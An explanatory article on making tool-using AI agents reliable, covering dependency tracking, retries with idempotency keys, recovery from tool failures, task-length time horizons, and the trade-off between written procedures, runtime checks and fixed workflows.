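The method scores each part separately. The model makes several attempts at one part, all starting from the same history and copy of the databases, and the training favours the attempts that pass. One passing attempt then becomes the starting point for the next part. For the 14-billion-parameter model, this raised the score on τ²-Bench, a customer service benchmark, from 64.0% to 67.6%. Scoring whole runs instead lowered it to 63.2%.

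| Model | BFCL V4 | τ²-Bench | Claw-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 41.0% | 32.4% | 24.7% |
| Agent-World-14B | 55.8% | 65.4% | 31.5% |
| WEFT-14B | 62.2% | 67.6% | 43.8% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 67.3% | 81.2% | 65.4% |
| WEFT-35B-A3B | 63.4% | 74.3% | 64.0% |

WEFT-14B beat Agent-World-14B, a model of the same size that other researchers trained in simulated environments. But the larger WEFT model scored below Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, its developer's own version, on all three benchmarks. The method is therefore an advance for small models, but the results don't show that it improves on the best training for larger ones.

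Mao and colleagues also used failed runs to repair the simulated services, tasks and checks. After three rounds, the share of tool calls in the training examples that returned an error fell from 1.76% to 0.96%. Errors were rare even before the repairs, so a model trained on these examples needed the checks on final data to learn about wrong values.

### Marking dependencies in a written plan

A plan can state explicitly which results each step uses. Nathan, Guha and Kumar (2026), in *Tool-Aware Planning in Contact Center AI*, had 14 models write plans for answering managers' questions about customer calls. One question asks for quality scores on unresolved calls in which the customer's mood improved. The reference plan has six steps:

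1. Find the unresolved calls in the database.
2. Search their transcripts for those where the mood went from negative to positive.
3. Extract the call numbers.
4. Fetch the scores for resolving problems.
5. Fetch the scores for professionalism.
6. Compare the two sets of scores.

Each step has a `depends_on` list of the steps that must finish before it starts. Steps 4 and 5 both list step 3, so they can run at the same time. Their instructions use the placeholder "(3)" for the call numbers.

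The list controls when a step runs, and the placeholder supplies its data. If a model lists step 3 but forgets the "(3)", step 4 runs at the right time but without the call numbers, and might fetch scores for every call in the database.

Across the 14 models, plans scored 93% for their `depends_on` lists but only 74% for format, which includes the placeholders. The format score also covers malformed plans, so it doesn't show how often the placeholders were wrong. Plans did worst, at 69%, on giving each tool an instruction it could carry out. For example, a model might ask the database how a customer's mood changed during a call, which only the transcripts show. Plans scored 71% on a measure that penalized using only one data source when the question needed both.

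Nathan and colleagues used a language model to judge most plans without running them, and most of the models date from 2024 and 2025. In a small test that did run the plans, on 200 questions, plans written by people had a win rate of 58.7%. Flawed plans written by a model had a win rate of 33.33%, which was worse than the 42.75% for no plan.

### References, typed outputs and source tracking

When the model uses an explicit reference such as "(3)", or a variable in a program, the harness copies the value, so the model doesn't have to write it out again. This prevents typing errors and invented values in that parameter. It also lets a program reject a plan that uses a result before any step has produced it. But if the model referred to the wrong item in the result of `find_customer`, the harness would still pass along the wrong value, 4417.

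Typed outputs label each part of a result, for example as an amount in pounds or an order number. This makes it harder to confuse pence with pounds or put an order number where a customer number belongs. Types don't help tell the two Anna Reeds apart either, because both have valid customer numbers.

The labels also have to reach the model. An MCP result can contain both a structured version and a text version of the same information. In *Localizing Post-Wire Semantic Changes in MCP Agent Frameworks*, Patodiya (2026) followed 18 test results through four agent frameworks. Google's framework kept the structured values throughout, while the other three lost some or turned them into text before they reached the model. In one test, the structured version contained the decision "deny" and the text version contained "allow". With default settings, the OpenAI and LangChain frameworks passed on only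 "allow".

The conflict was deliberate, and Patodiya didn't test how a model would react, but a shop could lose a refusal from `check_policy` in the same way. A schema check wouldn't help, because in Patodiya's development tests it accepted all 36 results whose meaning had changed but whose form was still valid. Recovering values from the text isn't safe either. It raised the number of correct readings from 49 to 74 out of 96, but also produced five wrong values and nine that the original result didn't contain.

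Source tracking records where each value came from and what evidence supports it. A harness that does this can block an invented value, which has no source, and can look up an old value again before a payment. But the wrong customer number has a source, because `find_customer` returned it. Catching this error requires recording why the agent chose 4417 and comparing that reason with the complaint.

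Suresh Babu and Indukuri tested such a comparison in their work on binding drift. They planted a wrong record early in 1,280 runs and counted the later actions that used a wrong record.

| Protection | Actions on a wrong record | Unnecessary questions | Workflows fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 907 | 743 | 29.2% |
| Keep the first record chosen | 2,746 | 1,040 | 0.0% |
| A second model re-reads the original request | 189 | 2,056 | 25.2% |

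Keeping the first record stops an agent from drifting away from a correct choice, but it also makes a wrong choice permanent. Having a small second model re-read the original request before each action cut wrong actions by 79%. It also nearly tripled unnecessary questions, and slightly fewer workflows finished correctly. The shop could limit both problems by re-checking only before `issue_refund` and `send_message`, since a wrong look-up does little harm if the agent corrects it before issuing the refund.

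## When a step fails or the run grows long

An agent can pick the right tool, call it at the right moment and fill in the right values, and the call can still fail because a service is down or the network loses the reply. The model then has to decide what to do next. A sensible procedure for the refund agent would be:

1. Find out whether the call took effect. An error like "`customer_id` must be a number" means that it didn't. After a timeout, the agent doesn't know.
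2. If the fault looks temporary, such as a busy server, wait and repeat the call, up to a fixed number of times.
3. If the fault looks permanent, such as a tool that the shop has switched off, look for another tool or combination of tools that gives the same result.
4. If there is no other route, undo any earlier steps that make no sense without the failed one.
5. Stop and report what the agent did, what it didn't do and what it couldn't confirm.

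A tool that returns a refusal has worked. If `check_policy` returns "refund not allowed", an agent that looks for another way to pay the refund is breaking the rule.

How much the agent can undo depends on its tools. If it books a flight and then finds no hotel, it may be able to cancel the flight. It can't unsend a message, so it should make calls it can't reverse only after the others have succeeded. If it has to undo several steps, it should start with the latest, because later steps usually depend on earlier ones. Sometimes there is nothing to undo. If `send_message` fails after the refund, the refund is still correct, and the agent only has to get the message out.

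### Retrying a payment without paying twice

When `issue_refund` times out, the request may have been lost on its way to the payment service, or the service may have paid the refund and its reply been lost. The agent sees the same error in both cases. Suppose the shop makes 1,000 refunds of £45 a day, ten of them time out, and in five of those the money has already moved. An agent that simply repeats the call pays five customers twice, which costs the shop £225 a day, and no tool returns an error for the second payment.

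A unique request key, which payment companies often call an idempotency key, prevents this:

1. Before the first attempt, the harness creates a key for this refund, such as `refund-9023-a`, and saves it.
2. The harness sends the key with the call. The payment service has no record of the key, so it pays and stores the key with the reference RF-118.
3. The reply gets lost, and the harness sends the same call with the same key.
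4. The service finds the key in its records and returns RF-118 without paying again.

Every attempt at the same refund has to use the same key. If the model generates a new key for each call, the service treats the retry as a second refund. The harness should therefore create the key and store it where a restarted run can find it.

An idempotency key doesn't help if the agent switches tools. If `issue_refund` times out and the agent calls `issue_credit` instead, the customer may end up with both the money and a voucher. The agent should call `get_refund_status` first, although a refund still in progress may not show up yet.

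### Hell or High Water

Wang, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Hell or High Water*, tested whether agents can find another way to reach an answer. They turned database queries into 4,450 functions and wrote 830 questions that an agent could answer in at least two ways that shared no functions. For example, one function might return the customers who bought a shop's most expensive lamp. The agent could get the same answer by combining a function that finds the highest lamp price with one that finds who paid it.

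The agent searched for functions and wrote code to call them. In the test condition, the first function it tried was switched off, and it got a message such as "function_987 is currently unavailable. Please try a different function."

| Model | Correct, all functions working | Correct, first function switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.4% | 41.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 64.1% | 35.3% |
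| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 38.9% |
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 38.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42.3% | 23.3% |

Much of the problem is again retrieval. In 53% to 66% of the failed runs, the agent's searches never returned the right function, whereas only 7% to 14% failed because the agent combined functions wrongly. When Qwen 2.5 had just three functions to choose from and didn't need to search, switching one off made little difference.

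Wang and colleagues also tested agents with only functions that couldn't answer the question. Llama 3.3 often stopped before it ran out of turns, while Qwen 2.5 usually continued. On the solvable questions, runs with correct answers took fewer turns than runs with wrong ones, so a limit on turns may prevent few correct answers.

### How newer models recover

*Hell or High Water* didn't include reasoning models. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 400 tasks that take 5 to 15 tool calls. Their benchmark, ToolMaze, makes a chosen tool fail temporarily or permanently. The tool either returns an error or fails silently by returning a well-formed but wrong result, such as a negative stock count. If a permanent failure leaves no other route, the agent succeeds by stopping properly. The researchers ran every test with an ordinary prompt and with one that warned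 the model about tool failures.

| Fault | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude, warned | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | 76.3% | 71.3% | 68.8% |
| Temporary, with an error | 49.0% | 75.5% | 59.8% | 65.3% |
| Permanent, with an error | 27.0% | 39.5% | 30.0% | 42.5% |
| Temporary, silent | 5.8% | 27.8% | 6.8% | 43.3% |
| Permanent, silent | 6.0% | 25.3% | 9.0% | 34.0% |

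GPT-5.5 averaged 31.2% across the four kinds of fault, or 43.6% with the warning. The warning helped a great deal with silent faults and did little harm when nothing was wrong, so part of the weakness is that models accept tool results by default. A large gap remained even with the warning. Zhu and colleagues also found that as models get larger, recovery improves 3.66 times more slowly than ordinary task success.

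Training and better records of past failures can help too. *Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models on ten sets of tasks, and tool failures lowered the score in 69 of the 70 combinations, by up to 46.7 percentage points. On retail tasks, giving the agent a structured memory of tool failures during the run improved robustness by 16.8 points without retraining. Reinforcement learning gave a gain of 6.3 points, which remained when the agent ran without the memory.

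Agents most often respond to a failure by trying the same tool again. In *Beyond Function Calling* (2026), they did so in 44% to 76% of runs, depending on the model, and stopped immediately in under 12%. Models that often switched tools did only moderately well, which makes sense because switching is the wrong response to a brief fault. When the researchers told agents that had failed what was wrong with the tools, the agents regained 60% to 80% of the accuracy lost to the faults. A harness often has some of this information, such as whether a server is busy or a tool no longer exists, and can put it in the error message.

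### Runs that go wrong without an error

An agent can also get stuck even when every call succeeds. In *Our AI Agent Executed the Same Successful SQL Query 254 Times*, Armin Catovic of the company Funnel (armincat, 2026) describes a trial that randomly assigned tasks to GLM-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.8. GLM repeated one successful database query 113 times in one run and 254 times in another. In one of these runs, it was trying to get more rows from a tool that only showed a preview of 20.

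GLM was faster per model call than Opus (7.8 seconds against 18.1), but it averaged 19 tool calls per task to Opus's 11 and took 14% longer overall. Catovic partly blames the harness, because some saved instructions named database tables that didn't exist and nothing blocked repeated calls.

A limit on errors wouldn't have stopped these runs because they produced no errors. The harness should instead check for repeated calls with the same parameters and the same result. It should allow some repetition, since an agent may have good reason to call `get_refund_status` several times while a payment goes through. armincat also recommends a budget for each run and tools that clearly distinguish a preview from a complete result. If the preview had included "20 of 3,400 rows; use `page` to see more", the agent could have tried `page` instead of repeating the same call.

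Other agents stop too early. *ComplexMCP* (2026) found that models often treated a temporary tool error as final and abandoned the task, and that this "polite surrender" limited GPT-5's score. Such a run appears to end normally, but the shop can catch it by checking whether the run met one of the stop conditions.

An agent can also lose track of its goal as its context fills up. *Beyond the Leaderboard*, a July 2026 synthesis of 27 papers, cites a study in which web agents succeeded on 40% to 50% of short tasks but on under 10% when the same tasks came within a longer history. The information they needed was often still in the context, but they failed mainly because they lost track of the objective and got stuck in loops. In another study it cites, coding agents in long conversations reread files, repeated calls that had already failed, and wrote redundant summaries that filled the context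 further.

One remedy, Context-Folding, has the agent do each subtask in a separate branch and keep only a short summary of it. The summary has to include everything later steps need. That includes rules such as the policy check, since dropping one would not raise an error.

### How success falls with length

Suppose each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and the agent can't repair a mistake. A run of *n* steps then succeeds with probability

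*P* = *p*ⁿ

If each step succeeds 99% of the time, a five-step refund succeeds 95% of the time, a 50-step run 61% and a 200-step run 13%. For a 50-step run to succeed 99% of the time, each step has to succeed about 99.98% of the time.

Retrying failed steps can make a long run much more likely to succeed. If every failed step returns an error and the agent can safely retry it once, with the same 99% chance of success, the 50-step run succeeds 99.5% of the time. If half the failures are silent, so that the agent never retries them, the run succeeds only 78% of the time. Once an agent can retry, most of the remaining risk comes from errors it doesn't notice.

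METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to do it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on METR's new tasks with checkable answers. The 27 hours are the person's working time, and the model may need much less.

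An agent that succeeds half the time may not be useful, so a shop would want to know the length at which it succeeds 90% or 99% of the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to estimate this. If the agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time, its success rate decays like a radioactive substance, and the 50% horizon *h* is its half-life. The chance of success on a task of length *t* is

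*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

With *h* = 27 hours, this gives about 4 hours at 90% success and 23 minutes at 99%.

### Whether the failure rate is constant

If the failure rate is constant, an agent's 80% horizon should also be about a third of its 50% horizon. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's figures for GPT-5 as 25 minutes at 80% and 2 hours 17 minutes at 50%. A constant rate would have given 44 minutes at 80%, so GPT-5 was less reliable on short tasks than the half-life suggests.

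METR fits a different curve, *S*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β), in which β sets how quickly success falls with length. GPT-5's two horizons imply a β of about 0.81. If a model with a 27-hour horizon had the same β, its more reliable horizons would be much shorter than a constant rate predicts:

| Success rate | Horizon with a constant failure rate | Horizon with GPT-5's β |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
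| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.9 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 6 minutes |

The last row is only an illustration. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that curves like GPT-5's can't establish that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on, although they seem to show it and Ord concluded in 2026 that it probably does. The curves can't settle this because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent fails 0.1% of steps in easy tasks and 5% of steps in hard ones, and half the tasks are of each kind. Its average failure rate is 2.6% at the first step. By the 51st step, nearly all the surviving runs are on easy tasks,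 so the average has dropped to 0.5%, although the risk within each task hasn't changed. Such a curve could appear even if the risk rose within each task.

Tasks seem to differ in how reliably an agent can solve them. Planned Obsolescence's *i underestimated ai capabilities again* reports that, of 19 tasks longer than eight hours, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time but only four reliably.

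To test whether length itself lowers accuracy, Zhao gave two open reasoning models the same task at two lengths and compared their accuracy on the steps both versions shared. In all four experiments, doubling the number of steps lowered accuracy on the shared ones. The largest part of the effect came from the longer lists the models had to read in the prompt. When the lists stayed the same length, asking for more steps made little difference to one model but still lowered the other's accuracy. For that second model, the longer lists explained only about half of the drop. The task was artificial, but the result suggests that a developer should first try to reduce what the model has to read.

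Errors in the context can also lead to more errors. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) cites an experiment on small models (at most 1.7 billion parameters) in which a record of a failed call raised the probability of repeating that call from 6% to 54%. Adding a software-generated description of the failure removed 76% of this effect. The model repeated the call most often when the failed attempt was deleted. Large models may behave differently. The paper also surveyed popular software for serving models and found none that adds a description of the failure, so the developer has to supply it.

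*Beyond the Leaderboard* goes further and claims that success falls faster with length than a constant failure rate would predict. It suggests this is because agents can rarely detect an early mistake and go back. That explanation is incomplete, since the formula *p*ⁿ already assumes that no mistake is repaired. For success to fall faster than that, the risk of failure at each step has to rise during the run, for instance because the context has filled up or contains earlier errors. Zhao's experiments and the small-model result show that this can happen, but not how often it does in ordinary work.

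The horizons are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimates that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so 27 hours could be anything from 12 to 62. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, while longer tasks get steadily harder. A small change in the data could therefore change an estimate of 23 minutes a lot. The shop would learn more by counting how often its own agent fails at each step of a refund.

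### Whether more scaffolding helps

Developers often respond to failures by adding scaffolding, which can mean more agents, more tools, more reasoning or more context. *Beyond the Leaderboard* groups the failures in its 27 papers into six clusters:

- wrong tool calls and parameters
- plans that fail to satisfy several constraints at once
- decline over long runs
- poor coordination between agents
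- unsafe actions, whether from unclear requests or from hostile text
- benchmarks that don't measure what they appear to

In these studies, extra scaffolding didn't consistently improve reliability and sometimes reduced it. In one study of seven systems that divide work among several agents, the gain over a single agent was often minimal. In another project, which recorded over 21,000 runs, higher reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most comparisons. In a test of ten agents, neither longer reasoning nor more attempts reliably helped. Longer reasoning stopped helping once the context was too full, and the agents often couldn't tell which of their attempts had succeeded.

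Additions that address a known fault have a better record. On TravelPlanner, a benchmark for planning trips with many constraints, GPT-4 produced a valid plan only 0.6% of the time, and stronger reasoning models reached about 10%. Combining reasoning models with formal verifiers and critics raised the best result to about 65%. The synthesis is a narrative review whose researchers didn't rerun any experiments, and many of its figures come from old models. But the pattern fits newer evidence from *Bench2Robust*, where the memory that helped was built specifically to record tool failures.

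## How much of the sequence to write down in advance

Another way to make an agent more reliable is to settle part of the sequence before the run starts. For refunds, the shop has at least five options:

| Option | What the shop writes | What puts the policy check before the refund |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | The result it wants, plus the tools | Nothing. The model may not know that the rule exists. |
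| Brief rules | The outcome and a few lines, such as "check the refund policy before you pay anyone" | The model, if it follows the rule |
| Written procedure | Step-by-step instructions for each case, including a refusal | The model, with more detailed guidance |
| Runtime checks | Brief rules, plus code that blocks `issue_refund` until `check_policy` has allowed a refund on the same order | The code |
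| Workflow | A program that makes every call in order | The program |

For an ordinary refund, an agent with a runtime check makes the same five calls in the same order as a workflow. They differ when a customer wants something else, such as to know what they ordered last month. The agent can look that up because the check applies only to `issue_refund`, while a refund workflow has no path for that question.

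*Procedural Memory for Language Agents* (Leung, Shen and Ye, 2026) describes a middle course, a graph that links each goal to its prerequisites. The harness can add the graph to the prompt as advice, or compare every proposed action with the graph and reject those that come too early. The graph fixes only a partial order and leaves the rest to the model, which can be dangerous if the graph omits an important constraint. In the paper's medical example, surgery requires both stabilising the patient and reviewing the insurance, and the graph has to specify which comes first.

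### AWS's case against fixed orchestration

AWS argues that the orchestration code developers wrote for earlier models now gets in the way of better ones. In SE Radio's *Clare Liguori on the AWS Strands SDK for AI Agents* (2026), Liguori, a senior principal engineer at AWS, says that models of the Claude 2 generation had no structured way to request a tool. They were supposed to reply in a strict format but often put a friendly sentence first, which broke the program that read the reply. AWS teams wrote software to catch such errors and to choose what information went into each prompt. By about Claude 3.5 Sonnet, models could choose tools well, and the teams found that this software was making their agents worse.

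One agent answered questions about AWS. Its harness searched the documentation before every answer and put the results in the prompt. But the model had already learned a lot about AWS in training, and loosely related results made its answers less accurate. Liguori reports that accuracy rose when the team made the search a tool that the model could call as needed.

Fixed responses caused similar trouble in Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant. When a classifier flagged a request as off limits, the system returned a standard refusal. After the switch to a model-driven design, the model received the classifier's result as information and could explain the problem or offer an alternative. AWS says work that had taken months now took weeks.

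Strands Agents' *What We Learned from One Year of Building Production Agents* gives an example of code that went out of date. Many customers built a graph of three agents around Claude 3.7 Sonnet. One agent listed the active alarms on their systems, another fetched the logs and a third formatted the report. Claude Sonnet 4 came out a few months later and was better at alternating between reasoning and tool calls, so there was little reason to split the work among three agents. A single agent with two tools could do the job, and its developer could adopt a new model by changing one line of code.

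These accounts come from a company that promotes its own toolkit and include no measured comparison of the same agent before and after. The explanation is still plausible, because a workflow preserves its author's assumptions about what a model can't do. But most of the code AWS threw away made up for weak models. A better model makes the software for repairing badly formatted replies unnecessary, but the shop still wants its policy check however good the model is.

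### Where a fixed path is worth having

AWS recommends graphs for processes with mandatory checkpoints, such as a financial analysis that has to go through research, risk assessment and regulatory review before anyone makes a recommendation. AWS teams have also used graphs for data processing that must happen in sequence and for compliance work where an audit trail has to document each step. But an analyst who discovers a gap can't ask for more research, because the workflow would have to finish and perhaps start again.

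A fixed path also lets a developer look for missing steps before anything runs. *Agentproof* (2026) describes a program that extracts the graph from an agent's code and searches it for dead ends, unreachable steps and missing human approvals. To test a rule about order, the program turns the rule into a state machine. For the shop, the two states would be "before" and "after" a favourable policy check. The program then explores every reachable combination of step and state, and reports a violation if any path arrives at `issue_refund` in the "before" state. A graph with ten steps has at most 20 combinations, so the search can cover them all, whereas tests cover only the runs somebody tried.

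The result applies to the graph, not to what a model does inside a step. If a step contains an agent that can call `issue_refund` itself, the search doesn't show that the agent will check the policy first.

Liguori accepts that some work needs guaranteed steps, such as verifying an applicant's income before approving a loan. But a loan approval workflow doesn't work for a customer who only asks how risky the loan would be. Liguori prefers a runtime check that blocks the approval tool until the agent has verified the income, but lets the agent choose its other steps.

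### The library experiment

Liguori tested this preference on a chatbot that renews library books. According to Strands Agents' *How Steering Hooks Achieved 100% Agent Accuracy Where Prompts and Workflows Failed*, it had five tools. They returned the user's card number, listed the user's books, showed whether a book was active or recalled, renewed a book and sent a confirmation. The agent had to follow four rules:

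- Check the book's status and look up the card number before renewing, and send a confirmation afterwards.
- Renew for no more than 30 days.
- Use the user's actual card number.
- Stay positive and encouraging.

The renewal tool needs a card number, which creates a data dependency unless the user has already typed one in. The status check is a rule prerequisite, because the tool renews recalled books without returning an error.

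Liguori built five versions of the agent. One had only the instruction "You are a helpful librarian", one had a short summary of the rules, and one had a detailed written procedure. The fourth had short general rules in its prompt and runtime checks, which Strands calls steering hooks. The fifth was a workflow, built as a graph of specialised agents. Each version went through each of six scenarios 100 times, making 3,000 runs in total.

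| | No instructions | Brief rules | Written procedure | Runtime checks | Workflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal renewal | 0% | 87% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| User asks for 90 days | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Book is recalled | 0% | 87% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| User gives a wrong card number | 0% | 57% | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| User asks the agent to be rude | 0% | 64% | 100% | 100% | 87% |
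| User only asks which books they have | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2% |
| **All runs** | **15.7%** | **82.5%** | **99.8%** | **100%** | **80.8%** |
| Average input tokens | 1,870 | 2,329 | 9,879 | 3,346 | 3,116 |
| Average output tokens | 401 | 430 | 459 | 598 | 1,125 |

When the agent tried to renew a book, a few lines of code checked the record of its earlier calls. If the agent hadn't looked up a book's status, the code blocked the renewal and returned the message "Check book status before renewing", so the agent could do that and try again. If the agent tried to finish without sending the confirmation, another check sent it back. A second model judged the tone, and a policy outside the agent enforced the 30-day limit.

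With brief rules, the agent failed 105 times. It skipped the status check in 43% of those failures and the confirmation in 40%. It seldom used the wrong card number or became rude, so most failures in those two scenarios must have had other causes, probably the same skipped steps. The prompt included "Recalled books cannot be renewed", but the agent didn't always realise this meant looking up the status. It kept the 30-day limit every time, perhaps because it could apply that rule without another call. A shop might do better to write "call `check_policy` before `issue_refund`" than "we only refund goods damaged in transit".

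### What the library results establish

The agent with no instructions failed all 500 renewal runs, but Liguori scored it on rules nobody had given it. It renewed every recalled book and accepted every request for more than 30 days because nothing in the tool descriptions ruled these out. These failures show that an agent can't work out an organisation's rules from its tools, not that it couldn't put the calls in order.

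The workflow's low score comes almost entirely from one scenario. It failed 98% of the simple questions, for which it had no path, and passed 96.6% of the renewals, compared with 79% for the agent with brief rules. Which of the two does better overall therefore depends on how many users only ask questions. If *q* is the share of questions, the pass rates are

workflow: 0.966 (1 − *q*) + 0.02 *q*

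brief rules: 0.79 (1 − *q*) + *q*

These are equal when *q* is about 15%. Questions made up 16.7% of the test, just enough to put the workflow behind. A developer could also sort the requests first, sending questions to the agent with brief rules and renewals to the workflow. With a perfect sorter, the pair would have passed 97.2% of runs. But Liguori points out that some users combine the two kinds of request, for example by asking which books they have and then asking the agent to renew them all.

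Runtime checks got a perfect score partly because the code tested nearly the same conditions as the scorer. An agent that skipped a step couldn't renew the book until it corrected the mistake. The score is still somewhat informative, because code can only block wrong calls. The model had to choose the right call itself, and in this test it corrected itself every time.

A check enforces only the conditions its author wrote down. As printed in the article, the renewal check requires the agent to have looked up the status of a book, but not necessarily the one it is about to renew. If the agent has looked up two books and one is recalled, the check blocks renewal of the other as well. It also compares card numbers only if the agent has looked up the real one, so an agent that skipped that call would pass. These problems didn't lower the score, but a user with several books could run into all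 three.

Strands Agents' *Lesson 7*, a tutorial that builds a refund agent, uses a similar check that blocks the refund tool until the agent has looked up a customer and an order history. The check doesn't compare either of them with the refund, so it would allow a refund on a different customer's order. The shop would have to check that the refund matches the customer, the order and the policy result.

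The article doesn't name the model, but Liguori told SE Radio that it was GPT OSS 120B, a small, cheap model whose weights OpenAI has published. Stronger models would probably follow brief rules more often, leaving less for the checks to correct. Liguori also noticed that some of the models tried reliably left out the confirmation, because they treated the job as done once they had renewed the book.

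The toolkit's maker ran the study on one short task with five tools, and the written procedure fell just one run short of a perfect score. The result supports adding checks to a small model, but it is weak evidence that checks work better than a good written procedure.

The difference in cost is clearer. If output tokens cost four times as much as input tokens, an average run with the written procedure cost about twice as much as one with runtime checks. But most of the extra input is the same text resent in every round, so the usual discount for repeated text could eliminate the difference.

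### What a written procedure adds

Procedures can give a model knowledge it lacks, as well as rules to follow. Several studies have measured the effect of the added knowledge separately from the effect of who controls the sequence.

Many developers now store procedures in skills, which are folders containing a file of instructions and sometimes scripts or templates. The harness shows the model a short description of each skill and loads the full instructions only when the model requests them. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks, with and without skills that experts had selected. The skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points.

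Strong models gained too. GPT-5.5 rose from 46.8% to 66.5% in OpenAI's Codex harness, and Claude Opus 4.7 rose from 43.0% to 61.2% in Claude Code. This doesn't contradict AWS, because the model can depart from a skill. However, the average gain probably overstates what a typical skill would add, because the reviewers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference.

A hierarchical task network is an older form of procedure that divides a task into subtasks, and those into smaller ones. In *Procedural Knowledge Improves Agentic LLM Workflows*, Hsiao, Roberts and Smith (2025) gave models these networks for four kinds of task. The agent worked on one subtask at a time and moved on only after a second model confirmed that the subtask was complete. One of the models they tested was GPT OSS 120B, the model from the library experiment.

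| Task | Model | No network | Hand-written network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose two flights and a hotel | GPT OSS 120B | 0% | 39.5% |
| Choose two flights and a hotel | Nemotron 70B | 0% | 11.6% |
| Find a recipe for given ingredients | GPT OSS 120B | 0% | 25% |
| Find a recipe for given ingredients | Nemotron 70B | 50% | 80% |

GPT OSS 120B solved about 70% of the hardest Blocksworld problems with a network and under 5% without one. The 20-billion-parameter version with a network did better than the 120B version without one.

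Part of this improvement comes from preventing a loop. Without a network, GPT OSS 120B tended to keep rereading the request and the problem specification until it ran out of turns. For Blocksworld, Hsiao and colleagues reduced this by adding to the goal that the agent should have notes on both files. The networks also brought more frequent checks on the agent's progress, so we can't tell from the study how much of the improvement came from the networks' knowledge and how much from the checks.

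Hsiao and colleagues give a condition for when dividing a task helps. If κ₁ to κₙ are the subtasks, it helps when

*P*(whole task) < *P*(κ₁) × *P*(κ₂) × … × *P*(κₙ)

Suppose a model completes each of four subtasks 90% of the time. It then completes the whole task about 66% of the time. Dividing the task therefore helps a model that would otherwise succeed 40% of the time, but hurts one that would otherwise succeed 80% of the time. The stronger model would need to complete each subtask about 95% of the time to match its 80% success rate on the undivided task. This is one way a structure that helped an early model could make its successor perform worse.

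Procedures also help less when the request already specifies what to do. In *How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?*, Xing, Lin and Lieberman (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on 85 Google Slides tasks, for a total of 1,275 runs. The agent received either no recording or a recording of a person doing the task, presented in one of four formats. On 43 vague tasks, such as adding a slide for questions, the best formats raised the pass rate from 76.7% to 90.7%. On 42 precisely described tasks, the rate stayed between 85.7% and 88.1% whatever the agent received.

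### How to write one

Short procedures work better than exhaustive ones. In SkillsBench, compact skills raised the pass rate by 19.0 points and standard-length ones raised it by 21.5, but comprehensive documentation raised it by only 0.7. Tasks with one to three skills gained 18 to 19 points, while those with four or more gained 10.1. These comparisons are between different tasks, so length may not explain the whole difference. Still, they are a reason to avoid what Liguori calls the "prompting treadmill", in which a developer adds another instruction after every failure until the prompt is full of exceptions.

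Grouping steps under their purpose may also help. A plain recording lists every click and keystroke in one sequence. Xing and colleagues' best format put the same actions under headings such as "Open text box tool". The agent passed 90.7% of the 43 vague tasks with this format and 86.0% with the plain list, a difference of only two tasks. Adding preconditions and expected results to the groups made no further difference. For the shop, the headings might be "Identify the order", "Decide whether the policy allows a refund" and "Pay and tell the customer".

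When a task uses several skills, an agent needs more guidance than the order in which to use them. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) varied only the guidance on combining skills in the 41 SkillsBench tasks with at least three. Giving each stage an objective, or showing which files each step needed from earlier ones, worked better than giving the order. Showing the files had its main advantage over stage objectives in tasks with five or six skills, where it scored 3 to 12 points higher. There were only 11 such tasks, so the size of that advantage is uncertain.

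Models don't seem to be good at writing procedures for themselves. In SkillsBench, three leading combinations of model and harness scored 8 to 12 points lower when they first wrote their own skills than when they had none. Sometimes the agent never found the files it had written, writing them took effort away from the task, or the instructions were wrong but stated with confidence. Hsiao and colleagues had better results when Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the task networks, but they had given it two valid examples to copy. Leung and colleagues recommend treating any procedure that a model extracts from documents as a hypothesis, since a model that makes mistakes about the order of steps may build them into the procedure.

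The sequence can also come from past runs. Liguori describes an AWS service that an agent could call only after gathering information from 18 others, which earlier models rarely managed reliably. The team saved the trajectories of earlier runs. For each new request, the harness found a similar old one and showed the model its trajectory to adapt. But a saved sequence can also hold back a newer model, which might find a better one. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) aims to measure whether an agent that remembers a successful run still needs a skill, but it has only four tasks so far.

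### When a procedure gets in the way

Even good skills lowered performance on 13 of the 87 SkillsBench tasks. Li and colleagues found that these skills prescribed a needlessly heavy method, replaced a better approach the model would have chosen itself, or pointed the agent to software it couldn't debug. The skills presented a single correct method without explaining when it applied or offering a simpler alternative.

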